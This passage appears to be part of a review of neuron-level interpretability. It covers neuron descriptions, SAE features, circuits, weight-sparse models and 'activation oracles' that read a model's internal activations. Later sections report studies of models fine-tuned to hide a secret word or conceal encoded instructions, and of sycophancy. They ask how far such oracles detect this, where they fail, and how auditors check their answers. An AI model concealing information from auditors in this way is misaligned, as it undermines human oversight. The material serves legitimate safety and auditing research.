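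*NeuronScope* (Liu et al., January 2026) lets the number of descriptions vary from neuron to neuron. GPT-4o first writes several broad explanations from the exemplars, keeping every plausible pattern. It then splits them into single conditions, such as "this neuron activates when it encounters the symbol '#'". A clustering program groups conditions with similar wording and keeps the most typical one from each group. GPT-4o then revises each of these for up to five rounds, writing eight candidates per round. To score the candidates, a fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B simulates the neuron. A neuron with five descriptions can therefore require scoring 200 candidates.

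The method found an average of 4.5 to 5.5 meanings per neuron in four layers of Llama-3.1-8B, and 2.2 to 2.5 in Gemma-2-2B and Qwen3-4B, two smaller open models. After revision, the average scores for the Llama layers ranged from 0.39 to 0.52. Revision raised scores consistently across all three models, but the comparison was with a version of *NeuronScope* that skips revision, so it shows that revising helps, not that several descriptions predict a neuron better than one. Liu and colleagues compare their descriptions with the single descriptions from Choi and colleagues' method only through examples. They also studied the 200 most frequently active neurons in each layer, which may not be typical.

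The examples suggest that the method overcounts meanings. The single description of neuron 12085 in layer 5 of Llama covers the names of certain US towns, including Corvallis, Auburn, Rolla and Pullman, often in connection with a university. *NeuronScope* replaces it with three descriptions: the word "Rolla", towns known for an institution or event, and any town in the world. These are narrower and wider versions of one idea, which the single description arguably captures better. For another neuron, three of the six final descriptions involve comments or the "#" symbol in computer code. Because the method groups GPT-4o's explanations by their wording instead of grouping the activations, it can count two phrasings of the same pattern as two meanings.

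Even a complete and accurate list of a neuron's triggers would not show which one is present when the neuron fires. If one of the three "social security" neurons in Pythia is active, the text might contain that phrase or any of the neuron's other triggers, and only the activity of the other two neurons can distinguish these cases. This is one reason researchers have turned to units that combine many neurons, such as SAE features.

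## Is the neuron too fine a unit, and do other units do better?

If understanding one neuron's activity means looking at other neurons too, a single neuron may be too small a thing to describe. The proposal that neurons are too fine a unit combines three claims:

- one concept involves many neurons
- one neuron mixes many concepts
- a model has too many neurons for anyone to read about them all

The claim about mixing implies that the neuron is too coarse a unit, since a neuron that responds to five unrelated things would need to be divided. The other two claims call for combining neurons into larger units. On the evidence so far, good descriptions are hard to write mainly because of mixing, and hard to use mainly because there are so many units.

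### Who makes each claim

Researchers usually give up on neurons because a single neuron can mix several concepts. Paulo and colleagues present sparse autoencoders (SAEs) as a response to this problem. Zhang and Wang formally require different concepts to correspond to different units, a condition that neurons don't meet.

Paulo and colleagues also mention the hypothesis that models encode concepts as linear combinations of neurons. On this view, a single neuron may have a good description, but that description doesn't identify the concepts the neuron helps encode.

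Hendrycks and Hiscott (2025), in *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability*, make a general case for larger units. They compare language models to other complex systems, in which many parts interact through weak connections. Meteorologists don't predict the weather by tracing molecules, and few psychologists explain behaviour one brain cell at a time. Hendrycks and Hiscott recommend representation engineering, which treats patterns of activity across many neurons as the basic unit. Researchers have used it to make models more honest and more resistant to attacks.

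Their most specific argument is about size. An advanced model's weights take up terabytes, while an explanation a person can hold in mind takes up perhaps a kilobyte, about a billion times less. If a paragraph could capture what the model does, a far smaller model should be able to do the same job. Any short explanation must therefore leave out unusual cases, which are often the dangerous ones.

This is a good argument against expecting a short summary of a whole model, but it applies to large units as well as small ones, since calling a direction "honesty" also leaves out unusual cases. A full set of neuron descriptions is also long. At 15 words each, the 917,504 descriptions for Llama-3.1-8B would total 13.8 million words, which would take a person 23 weeks to read at 250 words a minute for 40 hours a week. The descriptions for the 405B model would take about six and a half years. Nobody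 has to read them all, since a search program or another language model can find the relevant ones, but this only works if the descriptions are accurate.

Hendrycks and Hiscott also point out that models often keep most of their abilities after researchers remove entire layers. This suggests that many components share the work, so a single neuron is rarely essential. But a neuron that isn't essential could still have a describable function.

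In *How useful is mechanistic interpretability?*, an online dialogue between researchers, one participant doubts that a "French neuron" is really a neuron for French. This researcher argues that a model might have many neurons that fire on French text, and they can't all be doing the same thing. Each probably does something narrower, and much of its value to the model may lie in the difference between its actual activation and the one its label predicts. Another participant, who worked on the study that found such neurons, agrees that there are several and that some matter far more than others.

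If this is right, "fires on French text" describes the group well but describes each member incompletely. OpenAI's ablation scoring could test this.

### SAE features against neurons

SAE features address two of the three claims. A feature's direction can involve many neurons, and training encourages different concepts to have separate dictionary entries. But features increase the number of units to describe. The largest dictionaries Paulo and colleagues studied for Llama-3.1-8B have about 262,000 features per layer, 18 times the number of neurons.

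Paulo and colleagues tested neurons with the same procedure as SAE features, using Llama 3.1 70B both to write the descriptions and to score them. Neuron activations are rarely exactly zero, so they counted a neuron as active on a token only if it was among the 32 most active there, or the 256 most active in a looser version. They used the detection and fuzzing tests to measure how well the descriptions separated active examples from inactive ones, where guessing would score about 0.5.

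| Units described | Median fuzzing score | Median detection score |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 9B, 131,000 SAE features per layer | 0.76 | 0.74 |
| Gemma 2 9B, 16,000 SAE features per layer | 0.73 | 0.70 |
| Gemma 2 9B, neurons (top 32) | 0.62 | 0.59 |
| Gemma 2 9B, neurons (top 256) | 0.59 | 0.57 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, 262,000 SAE features per layer | 0.81 | 0.83 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, neurons (top 32) | 0.55 | 0.53 |
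| Llama 3.1 8B, neurons (top 256) | 0.54 | 0.53 |
| SAE with random directions | 0.55 | 0.54 |
| Random descriptions | 0.51 | 0.51 |

The features clearly did better. The descriptions of Llama's neurons were hardly more useful than random ones, which is surprising because Choi and colleagues' descriptions of neurons in the same model did well on other tests. The choice of examples probably explains much of the difference. Paulo and colleagues drew active examples equally from ten levels of activation, from weakest to strongest, and a neuron's weaker activations can have other meanings. Choi and colleagues' test used mainly the strongest activations.

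Features may also be easier to describe because they are rarer. At most 60 features are active on a token, so the average Llama feature is active on about 0.02% of tokens, compared with 0.2% for a neuron under the top-32 rule. A rare pattern may be easier to distinguish from random text, and neurons did score slightly higher under the stricter rule. But the SAE with random directions was about as sparse as the trained Gemma SAEs and still scored only 0.55, so rarity can't account for most of the gap. The directions the SAE learned are easier to describe than random directions or neurons.

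SAE features are still somewhat hard to describe. A quarter of those in the larger Gemma dictionary scored 0.67 or less on fuzzing. When people described 100 features, their median scores were 0.75 and 0.74, almost the same as the language model's. As with neurons, reading the same examples more carefully wouldn't have helped much.

### How features split and leave gaps

Researchers choose the size of an SAE's dictionary, and their choice affects what the features are. In a larger dictionary, a feature from a smaller one often splits into several narrower features. One feature for the word "stop" might become separate features for bus stops, for "don't stop" and for stopping a machine. Paulo and colleagues found signs of this specialisation in Gemma. In a sample of 10 million tokens, 30% of the features in the larger dictionary were active fewer than 200 times, compared with about 10% in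 the smaller one.

Splitting brings back the problem of the French neurons. Paulo and colleagues cite earlier work in which a significant fraction of feature descriptions couldn't be used to tell similar features apart. Those descriptions were accurate for a group of similar features but too vague to identify one of them. So an SAE, like a layer of neurons, can produce units that differ in ways their descriptions don't capture.

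Features can also have gaps. A general feature may fail to activate on some cases it should cover because narrower features have taken them over, which researchers call absorption. Suppose a dictionary has one feature for city names and another for Paris. Training rewards the SAE for using few features at a time, so the Paris feature may come to include the information that Paris is a city, and the city feature then does not activate on "Paris". Its exemplars would be London, Tokyo and Cairo, and "city names" would look like a perfect description. Someone who switched off the city feature to remove information about cities would not remove the information that Paris is one.

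An SAE's sum of features also only approximates the activation vector. The model computes with the whole vector, but no feature description covers the part that the SAE fails to capture (the reconstruction error). Neurons don't have this problem. In Llama, the output of an MLP block is exactly the sum of each neuron's activation times its output vector. Arora and colleagues give this as one reason to prefer neurons for tracing how a model produces an answer.

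### Polysemantic features that matter most

Zhang and Wang found that the features an SAE relies on most tend to be slightly worse than the rest. They measured how much each feature dominates the representation of a token x:

dominance of feature i = |z_i(x)| / (|z_1(x)| + |z_2(x)| + |z_3(x)| + …)

A feature's dominance is its share of the total activation on a token. If three features are active with values of 6, 3 and 1, their dominance is 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. Zhang and Wang averaged dominance over many tokens and divided each SAE's features into quarters, from most to least dominant, because a typical evaluation weights every feature equally even though some are used much more than others. In the median SAE, the ten features that fire most often, out of thousands, account for 7.8% of the activation on a token.

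To test a description, a language model used only that description to rank three texts on which the feature had low, medium and high activation. Guessing would get the order right a sixth of the time. Across more than 600 SAEs, the ranking was right 61.8% of the time for the most dominant quarter and 64.1% for the others.

This difference is small. Only 65% of the SAEs showed it, and two of the seven designs showed no significant difference. It was larger in some designs, reaching 5.9 percentage points in BatchTopK. A wrong ranking could also come from the explainer's errors, but Zhang and Wang found the same tendency in 210 SAEs trained on artificial data with known concepts, where they didn't need a language model as judge. The result is a reason to check the most active features first, but Zhang and Wang didn't test whether features are as mixed as neurons.

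Zhang and Wang's finding about duplicates matters more for descriptions. The most dominant features are more likely than others to have nearly the same output direction as another feature. In one such pair, from an SAE for Pythia-160M, one feature fires on "the" and the other on possessives such as "whose". In the test text they fired 316 and 57 times, but only seven times together. The natural descriptions of these two features would have little in common. Yet when Zhang and Wang added each feature's output direction to the model at places where neither feature was active, both raised the score of the same next word, "aim", by similar amounts (0.56 and 0.61).

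Zhang and Wang call this pattern feature sharding. A model might represent colour in one direction, while the SAE divides it into one feature for colour in descriptions of clothing and another for colour at the start of a sentence. Readers could have an accurate description of when each shard fires and still not learn that the model uses one concept. Among pairs of features with similar output directions, 21.5% fired in largely separate places, as would be expected from sharding.

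### Two hundred neurons for "is" or "are"

Many researchers who trace circuits use SAE features or similar units because they assume that a circuit made of neurons would be too large. Arora and colleagues tested this assumption on subject-verb agreement in Llama-3.1-8B. The model should give "are" a higher probability than "is" after "The parents", and a lower one after "The parent". Harder sentences put another noun between the subject and the verb, as in "The secretaries near the cars". The benchmark has four types of sentence, and for each type the researchers used 300 pairs to find the circuit and 40 others to test it.

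They first estimated how much each neuron contributes to the preference for the right verb:

contribution = (change in activation between the two sentences) × (effect on the preference per unit of activation)

If a neuron's activation is 3 higher after "parents" than after "parent", and each unit of activation adds 0.1 to the preference for "are", the neuron's contribution is 0.3. The effect per unit comes from a gradient, which measures how the output responds to a tiny change in the activation. Gradients can be misleading in a deep network because a large change may have a different effect per unit than a tiny one. The researchers therefore used RelP, which holds the nonlinear parts of the model constant for a given input when computing the gradient.

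They then kept the neurons with the largest contributions and fixed all the others at their average activations. If m is the model's preference for the right verb over the wrong one, the circuit's faithfulness is

faithfulness = (m with only the circuit intact − m with nothing intact) / (m of the full model − m with nothing intact)

For example, if m is 4.0 for the full model, 0 with every neuron fixed at its average, and 3.8 with only the circuit intact, faithfulness is 0.95. The researchers also did the reverse, fixing the circuit's neurons at their averages and leaving everything else intact. If the circuit contains all the neurons that matter, this should eliminate the preference.

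About 200 neurons, at most 0.04% of the model's total, were enough to get nearly perfect results on both tests. The number of distinct neurons may be lower, because a neuron is counted twice if it is used at two positions in the sentence. Circuits made of SAE features were no smaller. The improvement came from measuring neurons inside the MLP block instead of at its output, and from using RelP instead of the standard method.

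So a concept such as grammatical number involves hundreds of neurons, not hundreds of thousands. This is evidence against the strongest version of the claim that concepts are too spread out for neurons to be useful. But the evidence comes from a simple grammatical task with sentences built from templates, and the circuit leaves out the attention blocks, which carry information about the subject to the verb.

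The result is also consistent with Paulo and colleagues' comparison. Arora and colleagues counted how many units a behaviour needs, while Paulo and colleagues measured how well descriptions predict when each unit is active. A circuit of 200 neurons could be harder to interpret than a circuit of 200 features.

### From Dallas to Austin

Arora and colleagues also traced how the chat version of the model answers "What is the capital of the state containing Dallas?" To reply "Austin", it has to work out that Dallas is in Texas and then recall the capital of Texas. Researchers at Anthropic had studied the same question in one of their models using cross-layer transcoders, which resemble SAEs but learn to reproduce the outputs of MLP blocks from their inputs.

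The tracing found 257 neurons that each accounted for at least 0.5% of the total score of the model's top five answers. The researchers read Choi and colleagues' descriptions of these neurons and picked out 23 with particularly meaningful ones. These fell into six groups, which match the categories from the Anthropic study:

| Group | Neurons | Examples from the descriptions |
|---|---|---|
| Capital | 6 | The word in English or several languages; Washington, D.C. |
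| State | 6 | The word in English or several languages; statehood |
| Dallas | 2 | Houston; various places in Texas |
| Texas | 2 | |
| Say a capital | 4 | All four descriptions mention "capital" |
| Say Austin | 3 | Words ending in "un" |

To test the groups, the researchers multiplied the neurons' activations by a chosen number while the model ran. This changed the model's top answer for every group except "state". For instance, when they suppressed the "Texas" group, the model named the capitals of other states instead.

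One neuron in the "say a capital" group had a large effect by itself. Its description is about the word "is" in statements about state capitals. The researchers varied its activation between zero and twice its normal value on 50 questions about state capitals, and on most of them they could make the model answer with the state instead of the capital, such as "Texas" instead of "Austin" for the Dallas question. Single neurons can therefore have large and understandable effects, at least in this model and on this task. By contrast, *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons* had found no task in GPT-2 XL in which swapping one neuron changed the answer.

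The case study is weaker evidence about descriptions, because the researchers chose the 23 neurons for their meaningful descriptions. The other 234 neurons, 91% of those traced, don't appear in the account. Arora and colleagues, who favour neurons, acknowledge that a reasonably complete circuit still has too many for a person to interpret easily, and this circuit is for a single question with a one-word answer.

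### Descriptions that miss the neuron's part in a task

Arora and colleagues also compared the descriptions of some neurons in Choi and colleagues' database with what those neurons do in particular tasks. One task was addition, with all 10,000 sums of two numbers from 0 to 99. For each last digit, they found neurons that contributed to the answer mainly when the sum ended in that digit.

| Neuron (sign) | What the researchers found | Automatic description |
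|---|---|---|
| Layer 17, 4140 (+) | Plural nouns in several languages | Words indicating qualities or categories |
| Layer 19, 12056 (−) | Plural subjects in English, such as "they" | Direct references to objects or concepts |
| Layer 21, 10677 (−) | Contributes to sums ending in 1 | The word "and" before lists |
| Layer 28, 10436 (−) | Contributes to sums ending in 7 | Years such as 2017 or 1797 in historical contexts |

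When one random sum ending in 1 was compared with one that didn't, neuron 10677's contribution was higher for the sum ending in 1 in 99.9% of cases. Its automatic description doesn't mention numbers. The description of neuron 10436 contains a clue, because both of its example years end in 7, but the explanation refers only to years and not to their last digit.

The researchers had an advantage over the explainer, which wasn't told that plurals or last digits would matter. But these examples show that a neuron can have a simple role even when its description is poor. Its role can be clear in one task, while across text in general it appears to do something else or nothing in particular. To understand one behaviour, it may be better to describe what a neuron does there than to look for a description that covers all text.

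### Grouping neurons automatically

*ADAG*, which Arora and colleagues published in April 2026, takes this approach and also addresses the number of neurons. It traces a circuit for a set of related prompts, sorts the neurons into groups and has language models describe each group.

The sorting uses the same two kinds of evidence that *ADAG* shows its explainer: which words caused a neuron's activation, and how the neuron affected the likely answers. Two neurons belong together if they are similar in both. If a is the similarity of their inputs and b the similarity of their effects, with negative values set to zero, the combined similarity is

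S = 2ab / (a + b)

With a = 0.9 and b = 0.8, S is 0.85. If the two neurons respond to the same words but have opposite effects, b and S are both zero, however similar the inputs are. This is meant to keep such neurons out of the same group, because their effects would partly cancel out when researchers steered it. The formula worked as intended. With 64 groups, almost no pairs within a group had completely opposite effects, compared with about 10% to 23% for simpler methods.

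However, the 64 groups are not sharply separated. They scored 0.19 on a standard measure where 1 means that every group is compact and far from the others, and 0 means that the groups overlap. The researchers also have to choose the number of groups, so the boundaries partly reflect their choices, just as an SAE's features partly reflect the size of its dictionary.

On the Dallas question, *ADAG* found groups much like those people had picked by hand. The model normally gives "Austin" a probability of 96.5%. When the researchers switched off a group labelled "Dallas Texas", this fell to 52.7%, and "Oklahoma" rose to 22.1%. Switching off a group for the first token of capital cities made "Texas" the top answer, at 93.4%. Most groups had little effect when switched off alone.

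The researchers then applied *ADAG* to a prompt that sometimes gets the model to give dangerous advice about leftover pills. They traced circuits for about 150 variants of the prompt, sorted the neurons into 20 groups, and tested how each group affected responses to the original prompt. Without any changes, 28% of 50 responses were harmful.

| Label of the group | Neurons | Harmful responses with the group switched off | Harmful responses with the group doubled |
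|---|---|---|---|
| Pills safety redirect | 13 | 88% | 20% |
| Ridiculous-to-introductory | 23 | 12% | 90% |
| Urgent medication reminders | 51 | 0% | 52% |
| Medication safety deflection | 23 | 0% | 38% |
| Unsafe pill advice framing | 38 | 56% | 38% |

A group of thirteen neurons labeled "pills safety redirect" seems to help the model avoid giving dangerous advice, a useful result that would have been hard to get by reading single neurons. But other labels suggest the opposite of the group's effect. Harmful advice disappeared when "medication safety deflection" was switched off and doubled when "unsafe pill advice framing" was switched off. A safety team that used the labels to choose which groups to suppress would have made mistakes, so it would have to test each group's effect first.

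Grouping helps when a concept involves many neurons or when there are too many neurons to read one by one, but it doesn't separate the different meanings of a single neuron. *ADAG* avoids that problem by using a narrow set of prompts in which most of a neuron's other meanings never come up. Its descriptions may therefore not hold for other prompts. For example, a group that handles pill safety in those prompts might do something else in a conversation about tax.

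Others have automated the same work differently. *LLMs can annotate attribution graphs* skips the mathematics and gives the descriptions of features or neurons straight to a language model, which sorts them into groups. It found a group for the intermediate step, such as Texas, in 97 of 100 questions about capitals. This method is simpler than *ADAG* but depends on the quality of the original descriptions, so it would have had little chance with the addition neurons, whose descriptions are about lists and historical dates. In *Circuit Oracle*, Tan, Kabir and colleagues use several language-model agents to explore a circuit of transcoder features and answer questions about it, such as whether the model relied on an irrelevant clue. They note that experts need hours to analyse one circuit by hand, so features need automated analysis as much as neurons do.

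### Models with fewer connections

Another approach is to change the model so that its neurons are easier to describe. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) trained small transformers on computer code while forcing most of their weights to be zero. In the sparsest models, only about one weight in a thousand is nonzero. Each neuron therefore has only a few input and output connections, which makes the model less likely to spread one concept over many neurons.

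The researchers at OpenAI tested the models on 20 simple Python tasks, each with two possible answers. For each task, they removed as many parts of the model as they could while keeping its performance good. The remaining circuits were about 16 times smaller than those of an ordinary model that predicted code equally well.

One task is to close a quotation with the same kind of mark that opened it. The circuit for this has 12 parts and nine connections. One neuron in the first MLP block fires on both kinds of opening mark. Another is positive for double marks and negative for single ones. An attention head in a later layer uses the first neuron's signal to find the opening mark and copies the second neuron's signal to the end of the text, where that signal determines the closing mark. Both neurons have short, complete descriptions for this task.

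Gao and colleagues also tested their understanding of a second circuit, which the model uses to close a list with one bracket or two, depending on whether the list is inside another one. The model averages a signal for opening brackets over all the text so far. Two opening brackets among 10 tokens give an average of 0.2, but among 100 tokens they give only 0.02. Gao and colleagues therefore predicted that the model would fail on long lists, and it did. Ordinary models of similar ability failed in the same way.

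These circuits are favourable examples, because the researchers chose three tasks that looked simple and spent about a day on each. In harder tasks, concepts still involve several neurons that also do other things, though less than in ordinary models. Sparse models also need 100 to 1,000 times as much computing power as ordinary models of the same ability, and the method hasn't yet worked well beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights. Gao and colleagues don't expect it to produce models that compete with the best ones. They have begun training sparse models to imitate ordinary ones, so that a change to an understandable part of the sparse model can be translated into a change to the ordinary model. This worked for the type of quotation mark and less strongly for a second concept.

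*Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) examines single weights, which are even smaller units than neurons. It reports that a substantial fraction of the nonzero weights in sparse models can be explained one at a time, which isn't true of ordinary models. Single weights in sparse models are often no harder to describe than neurons, which suggests that the parts of ordinary models are hard to describe mainly because each is involved in so much, rather than because they are small.

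A model made of describable parts can still be too large for people to understand. Gao and colleagues expect that complex behaviour in more capable models would involve enormous circuits even if everything else went well, and that people would need automated tools to make sense of them. They also consider it possible that capable models perform some complex tasks in ways that have no simple description. If so, changing the unit would not give a simple description of how the models perform those tasks.

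## Can a model be trained to read activations and report what they hold?

A description of a neuron, a feature or a group of neurons is meant to apply to many texts. Researchers can also give a language model a single activation vector, taken from one token of one text, and ask what information the vector contains.

The description of a neuron in Llama-3.1-8B might be "compass directions", based on exemplars from many documents. The activation vector for "eastern" in "ski routes in the eastern Sierra" combines the outputs of thousands of neurons and many attention heads. A model that can read this vector should be able to answer questions that no description of a single neuron could, such as "What sport is the text about?"

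A simulator can check a neuron description on new text, but the vector for "eastern" belongs to one text. Researchers therefore mostly test a reader by asking it questions with known answers. However, the reader may work out an answer without using the vector in the way they hope.

There are also far too many vectors to describe in advance, so people have to choose which ones to ask about. Llama-3.1-8B produces 32 vectors per token, one after each layer, which makes 32,000 for a text of 1,000 tokens.

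### Putting a vector in place of a word

A transformer's layers work only on vectors, so researchers can run the model on a prompt with a placeholder token and, partway through, replace the placeholder's vector with one from another run. The remaining layers process the inserted vector as they would process the vector for a word.

A model can read and describe a vector without any training if the same model produced it, because all its layers add to the same residual stream and so use roughly the same coordinates. SelfIE and Patchscopes, two methods from 2024, rely on this. The prompt given with the vector can be a question or an unfinished sentence such as "The name of the city is", as Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues (2025) explain in *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?*

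The results depend heavily on how the vector is inserted and how the outputs are scored. The vector's length matters, so Li, Guo and colleagues, using SelfIE, multiplied each vector by 1, 5, 10, 25 and 50 and kept the best description. With Patchscopes, researchers usually insert the vector at every layer in turn and count a success if any output contains the right answer. Under this generous rule, Llama answered 38% of questions correctly across six sets of facts, such as the currencies of countries. With a single source layer and a single insertion point, its accuracy on the six sets ranged from 4% to 22%.

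Pan, Chen and Steinhardt (2024) trained the reader model instead in *LatentQA*. They recorded activations from conversations in which the subject model was told, for example, to talk like a pirate, and trained the reader to answer questions about those activations, such as "What is the assistant's tone?" Their method improved with more data and larger models. On the same six sets of facts, a Llama reader trained this way averaged 64%.

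### How researchers train an activation oracle

In December 2025, Karvonen, Chua and colleagues extended this approach in *Activation Oracles*. They wanted a single reader that could answer any question about a model's activations, including questions unlike those in its training. Their oracle is a copy of the subject model with an adapter, a small set of extra trained weights. They trained it on about a million examples of three kinds:

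| Training task | Source of the vectors | What the oracle has to answer |
|---|---|---|
| Instructions | Conversations with a model that has a system prompt | Questions about the model's personality, tone or constraints |
| Classification | Texts from seven existing datasets | Yes-or-no questions, such as whether a review is positive |
| Context prediction | One to 20 neighbouring tokens in web text or conversations | The one to 20 tokens that came just before or just after |

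Context prediction made up about 60% of the examples. It needs no human labels, since any text supplies both the question and the answer.

The oracle's prompt contains a placeholder for each vector. After the oracle's second layer, the researchers add each vector v to the vector h already at its placeholder:

h′ = h + ‖h‖ · v / ‖v‖

Here ‖h‖ is the length of h. If h = (3, 4), its length is 5. If v = (0, 20), the formula shrinks v to (0, 5), and the sum is (3, 9). Every inserted vector is scaled to the length of the vector it is added to, so the scale doesn't need tuning, as it does with SelfIE. However, the oracle receives only the direction of v, not its length. Karvonen and colleagues add the vector to h because replacing h made the lengths of the vectors at these positions grow out of control during training.

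Training requires little computation by current standards. It took 10 hours on one high-end graphics processor for an 8-billion-parameter model and 90 hours for a 70-billion-parameter one.

### Finding a hidden word

The best-known test of an oracle uses models that play a version of the game Taboo. Other researchers had fine-tuned 20 copies of Gemma-2-9B, each to give hints about one secret word, such as "moon", without writing it. Karvonen and colleagues recorded a copy's activations while it answered a prompt, inserted them into the oracle and asked the oracle for the word. The prompt didn't contain the word, and the oracle hadn't been trained on activations from fine-tuned models.

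The oracle named the word in 21% of cases, compared with 4% for the best earlier method that used the model's internals. On a second task, in which a model follows encoded instructions and conceals them, the scores were 59% and 52%, though simply prompting the model to complete a phrase like "The secret is" worked better than either. When given the difference between a fine-tuned model's vectors and the original model's, the oracle could often identify the subject of the fine-tuning, such as risky financial advice. It did about as well as a specialised method that needed tuning for each task. The fourth task was guessing a user's gender, and the oracle matched or beat every earlier method on three of the four.

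Results on the hidden word vary widely between studies. In *Confidence and Calibration of Activation Oracles*, Torrielli and colleagues tested four oracles, which named the right word between 17% and 65% of the time. Accuracy depends heavily on which layer the vectors come from. For Qwen3.6-27B, the oracle was right 6% of the time with vectors from halfway through the model and 41% with vectors from three-quarters of the way through. An oracle may therefore fail only because the researchers took vectors from the wrong layer.

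Oracles did better when their training was more varied. Karvonen and colleagues compared oracles trained on the instructions task alone, on instructions and classification, and on all three tasks. Those trained on all three did best in ten of twelve combinations of model and test. To separate the effect of variety from that of quantity, they also trained one oracle on 400,000 examples of the first two tasks and another on 400,000 examples of all three. The second did better on most tests, and training on the full million examples improved results further.

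The oracles also make frequent mistakes, and nothing in the wording of an answer reveals them. Torrielli and colleagues asked oracles to rate their own confidence from 0 to 100, but the ratings gave no useful signal, and one oracle's average rating was higher on wrong answers than on right ones. Asking the same question many times and checking whether the answers agree works better. In a test in *Building Better Activation Oracles* (Bauer, De Schamphelaere and colleagues, 2026), single answers were right 46.6% of the time. When at least eight of ten answers agreed, the agreed answer was right 94.3% of the time, but only 19.4% of cases reached that level of agreement.

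If an auditor can list the possible words beforehand, it is better to have the oracle score each one. This raised accuracy for all four oracles in Torrielli and colleagues' study, and more than doubled it in the best case. In a real audit, though, the auditor often won't know which words to list.

### Reading the vector or guessing from context

An oracle could answer correctly in two ways that reveal little about the subject model. It might reconstruct the text around the vector and answer from that, which researchers call text inversion. It should be good at this, since most of its training is predicting nearby text. Or it might answer from its own knowledge of the world, which it shares with the subject model because one is a copy of the other.

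Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues tested both possibilities on earlier readers. They first gave an ordinary model the original text and the question, with no vectors at all:

| Model | Trained reader (LatentQA) | Untrained reader (Patchscopes) | Text only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.64 | 0.38 | 0.64 |
| Ministral-8B | 0.61 | 0.27 | 0.68 |

A model given only the text matched or beat the readers. A separate model was also trained to reconstruct the text from the activations, and an ordinary model that saw only the reconstruction did about as well as the trained reader on most of the six sets. These questions therefore can't show whether a reader has found anything beyond the input.

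They then taught Llama facts about invented people and gave readers its activations on a person's name. When the facts fitted the names, for instance when someone from Portugal or Brazil had a Portuguese-sounding name, the trained reader was right 33% of the time on average. Accuracy fell to about 4% when the researchers shuffled the facts among the people, and to zero when the people, countries and foods were all made up. In a further experiment, only the reader was trained on the made-up facts. It still gave the correct favourite food in 45% of cases, though the model whose activations it was given had never been trained on those facts.

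Activation oracles do somewhat better. In Karvonen and colleagues' version of the shuffled test, oracles for open models scored about 14%, up from 5% without training, and the score for Anthropic's Claude Haiku 3.5 was 35%. These low scores may partly reflect how hard the facts are to extract from the vectors by any method. In a similar test, even a linear probe, a simple classifier trained directly on the activations, was right only about a quarter of the time.

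Jakkli, Rajamanoharan and Nanda (2026), in *Current activation oracles are hard to use*, looked for cases where the nearby text stays the same but the model's situation changes. They gave Qwen3-32B problems that either included all the necessary measurements or lacked some, and took activations from neutral phrases such as "That means we only need to". The oracle gave the same classification in 53 of 54 cases and never correctly identified what was missing. The activations on such phrases may contain little about the missing measurements, in which case no method of reading them could have done better.

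They also edited the model's earlier reasoning to change why it was about to reconsider an answer. The oracle sometimes updated its explanation, but every correct update repeated a keyword from just before the tested tokens. In one case, it switched from mentioning algebraic identities to mentioning the units digit, and the phrase "units digit" appeared in the preceding text.

Many answers were also too vague to test. A judge model classed 49.4% of the oracle's descriptions of reasoning as vague or generic. When the oracle had to be specific, it often made things up. For example, it repeatedly answered "10" or "12" when asked to predict the results of arithmetic problems, including one whose result was −8,369.

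Text inversion can't explain all of an oracle's answers. The secret word in the Taboo test appears nowhere in the text, so the oracle has to get it from the activations. *Selecting The Most Informative Tokens in Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) reports a similar result for natural language autoencoders, a related kind of reader. Running the same text through three models with different secrets led to three different answers. Jakkli and colleagues themselves found that an oracle could detect a weak push towards talking like a pirate before the model's writing visibly changed.

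The Taboo test may be unusually easy, however. Fine-tuning a model to focus on one word can leave a trace of that word in its activations even when the conversation is about something else. A concept that a model represents only briefly, without such fine-tuning, might leave a much fainter trace.

Some of the failures come from the training data and the way researchers score the answers. Bauer and colleagues split a model's written reasoning in two and built a new set of questions about the second part that the text of the first part doesn't answer. This and other changes, such as using five layers at once, raised the average score on their benchmark from 0.244 to 0.435, where 0 is chance. The share of answers free of made-up details rose from 68.8% to 84.6% once the answers were specific enough to check. The researchers still describe the gain in capability as marginal.

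They also found that oracles based on Qwen tend to answer "No" to any yes-or-no question. On one test for sycophancy, or telling users what they want to hear, the original oracle's accuracy was 0.50, the same as guessing. But its AUROC, the chance that a random positive case scores higher than a random negative one, was 0.83. AUROC doesn't depend on the cutoff between yes and no. The bias doesn't explain all the poor results, because Jakkli and colleagues had already measured AUROC on their own sycophancy test and got only 0.60.

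The best check on any single answer is to keep the text the same and change the vector. If the oracle's answer doesn't change, it probably came from the text or the oracle's own knowledge. If it does change, the vector affected it, but the answer might still contain a conclusion the subject model never reached. Anthropic gives the example of a model that has picked up several clues about a user without concluding that the user is Irish. An oracle might combine the clues and report "Irish" itself.

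### Whether a model reads itself best

Most oracles are copies of the models they read. Li, Guo and colleagues tested whether a model has privileged access to its own internals by training several models to describe the SAE features of Llama-3.1-8B, using the features' existing descriptions as the correct answers. Models whose vectors were different in size from Llama-3.1-8B's also had to learn a conversion.

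They tested the explainers on features held out from training, and on two things the training hadn't included: whole activation vectors, and the difference between the vectors for two similar sentences. A simulator then used each description to predict how closely the model's vectors on different tokens align with the one described. These are the simulation scores:

| Explainer | Held-out features | Whole vectors | Differences |
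|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B (the subject itself) | 0.45 | 0.50 | 0.32 |
| Llama-3-8B | 0.45 | 0.49 | 0.32 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 0.43 | 0.47 | 0.30 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.41 | 0.21 | 0.12 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 0.40 | 0.13 | 0.12 |
| Llama-3.1-70B, with conversion trained first | 0.45 | 0.34 | 0.21 |
| Description of the most similar training feature | 0.34 | 0.39 | 0.19 |
| SelfIE, best of five scales | 0.36 | 0.43 | 0.21 |

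Llama-3.1-8B explained itself far better than Qwen3-8B explained it, and better than the much larger 70B model did. But the earlier Llama-3-8B explained it just as well. The 70B model also improved greatly when the researchers first trained a conversion to match its vectors to Llama-3.1-8B's. The advantage therefore seems to come mainly from having coordinates similar to those of the model being explained. A closely related model has these too, so the results can be explained without assuming that Llama-3.1-8B has any special knowledge of itself.

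Similar coordinates still reduce the amount of training needed. After training on 1,024 features per layer (0.8% of the training set), Llama-3.1-8B reached 71% to 89% of its final scores, while Qwen3-8B, whose final scores were lower, reached 24% to 66% of them.

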